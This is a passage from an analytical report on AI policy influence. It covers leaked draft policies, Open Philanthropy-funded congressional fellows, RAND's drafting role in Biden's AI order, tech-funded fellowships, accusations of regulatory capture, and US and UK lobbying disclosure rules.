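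Because both governments could disown the leaked drafts, neither had to explain its changes, though each could have done so in a paragraph. The Commission declined to comment on dropping the ban, and its white paper did not mention that it had considered one. The White House never said why it had removed its attack on California's law.

### What a few days of reaction can measure

The reaction to a trial balloon mostly shows which groups are already organised. In Brussels, the replies that made the news came from two of the world's largest technology companies and from groups that had campaigned on facial recognition since at least the previous autumn. In Washington, Hall and Montoya-Boyer, whose organisations follow federal policy professionally, had statements ready within hours.

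The White House already knew from the 99–1 vote that the Senate disliked a moratorium on state laws, but an executive order needed no votes. The reaction to the leaked draft was politically useful because it showed that Republican governors would also publicly oppose an executive order, and how strongly.

Reporters obtained the full text in both cases, which makes a leaked draft a better test of a proposal than a hint from an aide. Crowell & Moring identified legal hurdles within five days and Public Citizen analysed the draft's legal basis, which neither could have done from a headline. In Brussels, careful readers could also see that the drafters advised against the ban, but the public debate was about whether to impose one.

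People who don't follow the news about a policy are missing from the results. A commuter at one of the 134 German stations probably didn't know that the Commission was discussing facial recognition, and someone in a rural county probably didn't know that their state might lose broadband money over an AI law. The Commission's 90-day consultation gave such people more time to respond, though organised groups are more likely to answer a consultation.

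A trial balloon can't show what a policy would do in practice. The draft facial recognition ban proposed a period of three to five years because nobody had a sound method for assessing the technology's effects, and a week of collected opinions could not provide one. Similarly, the reaction in November 2025 could not settle whether courts would accept the claim that state AI laws interfere with trade between states.

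### Does withdrawal ruin an idea?

The facial recognition ban suggests that a government can publicly drop an idea and later return to it. Fifteen months after the leak, the Commission proposed a prohibition. The leak may have helped a little, because campaigners could use the December draft to show that the Commission had once considered going further. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* compared the white paper with the leaked draft on this point.

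However, the groups that wanted a ban existed before the leak, and the Parliament took up the idea for its own reasons. They would probably have pressed for a ban even if the December draft had never leaked. If the Commission released its internal records from 2020 and early 2021, they could show whether staff treated the early ban as a warning or a starting point.

The leak may also have done lasting damage to the broader version of the ban. The Commission never again proposed to stop both companies and public bodies from using the technology in public places. Smith's comparison gave opponents a simple argument against blunt bans, and the press reported within two weeks that the EU had dropped this one. But the broader version may never have had enough support, since its own drafters argued against it.

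When the Commission dropped its moratorium, more than 100 organisations were already on record as wanting one. An AI safety proposal with fewer supporters might fare worse. If a government floated a licence for frontier AI developers and withdrew it a week later, the licence would need supporters outside government who were willing to keep asking for it. Otherwise officials would mainly remember that somebody had tried it and given up.

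## Funded advisers in Washington and the rules on disclosure

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published by Politico in October 2023, described AI specialists in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. The foundation gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

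Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, was on trial that month for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, so advocates had a reason to play down any connection.

### Fellows in Senate offices

Open Philanthropy paid the specialists through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Bordelon said the funder had effectively created in 2022. Horizon fellows worked for Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators who ran the closed AI forums with Schumer, and photographs showed at least two fellows inside the opening session. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for AI developers.

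Some critics saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their funder has an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had attended the first forum, was more worried that the attention to extinction risk would push aside bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead.

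Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or choose which offices fellows joined. However, according to a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, the fellowship would consider people who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", while also valuing "ideological diversity". Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, denied any financial motive and argued that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies most. Blumenthal's and Heinrich's offices said the senators made their own policy decisions.

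Bordelon documented the money and the jobs but did not identify any clause that a fellow had changed. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. When the senators published their roadmap seven months later, they left out licensing, the policy critics most feared the network would obtain.

Much of the story was already public. Open Philanthropy (2022) listed a grant of $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows and described the work they would do in congressional and executive offices. Horizon's website named the fellows and where they worked. Fortune (2023) nevertheless described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence". The information was not widely known, since few people outside the field would have looked at a grants database.

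### A licensing draft with forty readers

Bordelon also reported on a previously undisclosed email from April 2023, in which Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, sent a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. Alstott said he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

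RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott wanted privacy because the text was not final. That is a good reason to withhold a draft but a weaker reason to withhold its author's name. A staff member who received a forwarded copy without the name could not have taken Alstott's views on AI risk into account or asked who funded his employer.

The 40 staff may have found serious faults in the proposal, but there is no public record of their comments. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing framework that autumn, but Bordelon found nothing showing that they took it from Alstott. Alstott was relying on more than 40 people in Congress and at Omidyar to keep the proposal private.

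### RAND and President Biden's order

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped to write Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz summarised the evidence in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. According to Politico, Alstott and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section that required developers to report on their models. RAND's spokesman said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

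RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and its staff were among the critics. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of employees raising concerns about the think tank's AI work. Some feared that it had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas. RAND said its funders did not influence its recommendations. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion. This is consistent with RAND's statement but leaves much to one person's judgement. Matheny also sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic.

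Governments often ask think tanks for draft text, and Bordelon himself did not find RAND's closeness to the White House unusual. An AI researcher, whom Liberty Nation quotes from Politico's story, said that an adviser who helps officials draft their own priorities is giving technical assistance, while one who first suggests the priorities is running an "influence operation". By that definition, most of what Kingdon's specialists do would count as an influence operation. The stronger objection is that the public didn't know about RAND's part until after Biden had signed, and still can't compare its drafts with the final text.

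Bordelon also reported that Open Philanthropy funded so many organisations that people who doubted its focus on extinction were reluctant to say so on the record. If this is right, its grants reduced the number of informed critics who might have tested its ideas. Bordelon relied on people who would not give their names, so it is hard to know how many there were.

### The House committee's letter

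On 14 December, six members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency setting up the US AI Safety Institute. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that committee staff had learned in November that NIST planned to give research grants to two outside groups without any apparent competition. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

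The six lawmakers complained about AI safety research as well as NIST's procedure, saying that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". They cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review, but did not name RAND. Two people with knowledge of the plan said RAND was one of the intended recipients.

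NIST replied that it had decided nothing and was exploring a competitive process, so the committee got at least a promise of more openness. The episode also harmed the wider field, because the lawmakers' complaint covered researchers with no connection to RAND.

### Fellows paid for by technology companies

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) found the same arrangement on the industry side. The American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in Senate offices in October 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 per cent of the funding. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the programme over dinner in July and asked friends at the companies to contribute.

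The companies said they had no say in choosing fellows or offices, and Open Philanthropy had said almost exactly the same thing. Horizon contributed $150,000 to the same programme, and Heinrich and Rounds had fellows from both Horizon and that programme. These overlaps make it harder to argue that the safety network and the technology companies were running rival operations in Congress.

Both programmes existed because Congress lacked its own experts. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, recalled having to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill because nobody in Congress could. He later founded TechCongress, a fellowship programme that no longer takes corporate money. Two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third managed to. Without paid fellows, many offices would have had to rely on lobbyists.

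### From fellowships to "regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. In Bordelon's October article, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian accused the safety network of using fear to pursue it. He summarised the network's message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". He had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and wanted stronger rules on AI's present harms.

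Opponents of regulation soon repeated the charge, while left-wing critics attacked the network for other reasons. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) accused the network's think tanks of infiltrating the government to restrict Americans. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused them of using their access to the White House to promote an arms race.

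Cruz turned the press reports into official inquiries. In July 2024, he asked four agencies about staff paid by outside groups, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. In a September letter, he asked RAND to name everyone there who had worked on Biden's order. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI; neither company funds it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent.

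David Sacks, President Trump's White House AI adviser, said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, according to Fortune (2025). He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll doesn't show what caused the difference. Open Philanthropy replied that technology had greatly improved human wellbeing and that the foundation supported nonpartisan work on managing the risks. The same month, officials wrote the charge into the draft order against state AI laws, but they removed it before Trump signed the order.

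Opponents have continued to raise donor funding in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show how Matheny, then a White House official, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre funded by Open Philanthropy. Buchanan helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later supported. He said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. The government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, which weakens the suggestion that a donor was paying for his work. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a Bull Moose Project report that puts the spending of a "doomer" donor network at $5.9 billion. Fortune's 2025 article cited an estimate of more than $1 billion for work on existential risk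 from AI, so the larger figure may include spending on other causes.

Companies do not always seek the rules that safety advocates want, which is a problem for the capture theory. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", while OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. Private influence also works against regulation. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that in May, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump not to sign an order creating government tests for advanced models. Trump postponed the signing while executives were travelling to the ceremony.

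Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Moskovitz has moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Cruz, who pursued the accusations furthest in Congress, still spent part of 2026 negotiating a Senate bill to prevent AI catastrophes.

### What advocates said to one another

A few weeks after Politico's first article, two advocates published *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue about whether people in their field were hiding too much. One was Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, and the other had recently moved to Washington to work on policy. Both were glad that Politico had published the article.

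Habryka did not mind people leaving out extinction when a listener had no background in the subject, but he objected to advocates in Washington who recruited friends into important jobs and asked them to hide how well they knew each other. After FTX, he argued, the public had good reason to want to know about such connections. He feared that people who discovered a close-knit group with unexpected power in government would react like the anti-communists of the McCarthy era, suspecting everyone because they couldn't tell who was involved. Cruz asked for the names of RAND's staff less than a year later, though by then a presidential election was also under way.

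The Washington advocate had more sympathy for privacy. Journalists usually mentioned the movement's scandals but not its expertise, and the advocate had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they raised existential risk. But colleagues had also asked the advocate to play down their friendship if anyone inquired, so the advocate had to either mislead people or seem disloyal. The advocate decided to answer honestly when asked, never ask others to conceal a connection, and feel free not to volunteer one. Horizon did fairly well by that standard because it named its fellows on its website, while Alstott's request to keep his name off the internet did badly.

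Aims can be hidden too. The advocate often moved quickly from extinction to a nearer danger, such as terrorists using AI, because it was easier to connect to a policy. Each statement was true, but an official could leave without realising that the advocate thought everyone might die. Habryka's example was Matheny, who answered "I don't know" when a senator asked how likely apocalyptic risks were and how soon they might come. Habryka considered this evasive, but it may have been an honest answer, and the senator could not tell which it was.

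The dialogue was partly a response to a post by Conjecture, an AI start-up, which accused many people in AI safety of lying about their beliefs. Habryka agreed with much of the post but said that Gabriel Alfour, then at Conjecture, had once pressed him to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they made diplomacy harder. Habryka's account suggests that even people who condemn quiet tactics may find them useful when they have something to lose, though the Washington advocate had heard a somewhat different account. Habryka and Alfour later discussed the disagreement publicly in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*.

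In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka also argued that public campaigning helps private work. He said that policy specialists had spent about five years urging others to keep quiet about extinction, for fear of looking ridiculous. In 2023 people ignored them and published open letters, and he believed these letters moved governments. He admitted that ChatGPT might have done so instead.

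ControlAI's experience supports part of his argument, since its advisers open their private briefings by handing over one of those letters. When a visitor's position is public, an official also knows what the visitor wants before the meeting, and a reporter has less to expose afterwards. Publicity doesn't prevent hostile coverage, as Horizon found, but it makes that coverage easier for the people named to answer.

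Private work can also take money from public campaigns. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* cited the campaigner Holly Elmore's claim that many funders would not pay for public campaigns to pause AI because doing so might reduce their influence with AI companies. If she is right, the network was weakening public pressure that might have made its private advice more persuasive.

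### What American law makes public

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an employee counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that employer or client on lobbying over three months. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it also spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. It must then report its lobbying spending, the issues and bills it lobbied on, and the chambers or agencies it contacted, but it need not name the officials or publish what it gave them. A researcher who briefs Congress one day a month will normally stay below the 20 per cent limit. Written answers to an official's request for specific information don't count as lobbying contacts, so Anthropic could argue that sending its draft bill to offices that had asked for it was not a lobbying contact.

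The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the president or federal agencies to have balanced membership, announce their meetings, usually open them to the public and make their papers available. It does not cover Congress, so Schumer's forums could meet in private. It also generally excludes advice from a single person or organisation, such as RAND's drafts for Biden.

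The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but its fifth exemption covers internal documents written before a decision. Courts sometimes extend the exemption to papers from outside consultants, though in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to outsiders pursuing their own interests. Agencies can no longer use it to protect deliberations more than 25 years old. The act does not cover Congress or the president's closest advisers. The public can start requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030, though some restrictions will last longer.

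The law that lets outside groups lend staff to the government does not require agencies to report these assignments to the central personnel office, according to a government audit cited in Cruz's letter to the National Science Foundation, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The Washington Examiner obtained Buchanan's agreement, but anyone requesting such a document has to know whom to ask about.

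### What British rules make public

British government departments regularly publish lists of the meetings that ministers and the most senior civil servants hold with outside organisations, giving the date, the organisation and a few words about the purpose. The lists omit meetings with more junior officials and most meetings with special advisers, the political aides who often read proposals first.

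The UK register of consultant lobbyists, created by a 2014 act, covers even less. A VAT-registered firm must join it if the firm contacts ministers or permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, on behalf of a paying client. The firm lists its clients but not whom it contacted or why. Staff who lobby for their own employer need not register, whether they work for Google or ControlAI. Scotland's stricter register covers in-house staff who lobby members of its parliament face to face, though it exempts many small organisations.

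| Contact | What the public can find | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| A company's registered lobbyist gives Senate staff a draft bill | Quarterly spending, the subject and "Senate" | Which offices, and the text |
| A think tank sends the White House draft clauses | Usually nothing for at least five years after the president leaves | Who wrote which words |
| A non-profit lends an expert to a US agency | The agreement, if someone requests it | Any central list of such staff |
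| A chief executive meets a British minister | Date, company and a short description | What either of them said |
| A campaigner briefs an MP or a special adviser | Usually nothing | The whole meeting |

Neither system covers a memo to a junior official, a conversation between friends, or a draft from someone who isn't a professional lobbyist. CeSIA's method would leave few traces in either country.

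British ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry and about one with ControlAI, according to one count. This shows that companies have far more access to ministers, but the ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares a whole industry with one campaign group. If 100 companies had shared the 530 meetings equally, each would have had about five. A fairer comparison would include every safety group, university and trade union that met a minister about AI.

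The descriptions are also so short that a researcher has to guess whether some meetings were about AI. A company may have discussed building a data centre without mentioning safety rules. ControlAI's briefing of the prime minister's office does not have to be listed if only advisers attended, and the ministerial lists do not cover its more than 160 meetings with parliamentarians and their staff. The count therefore measures only one kind of access, and researchers cannot tell from it whose argument a minister believed.
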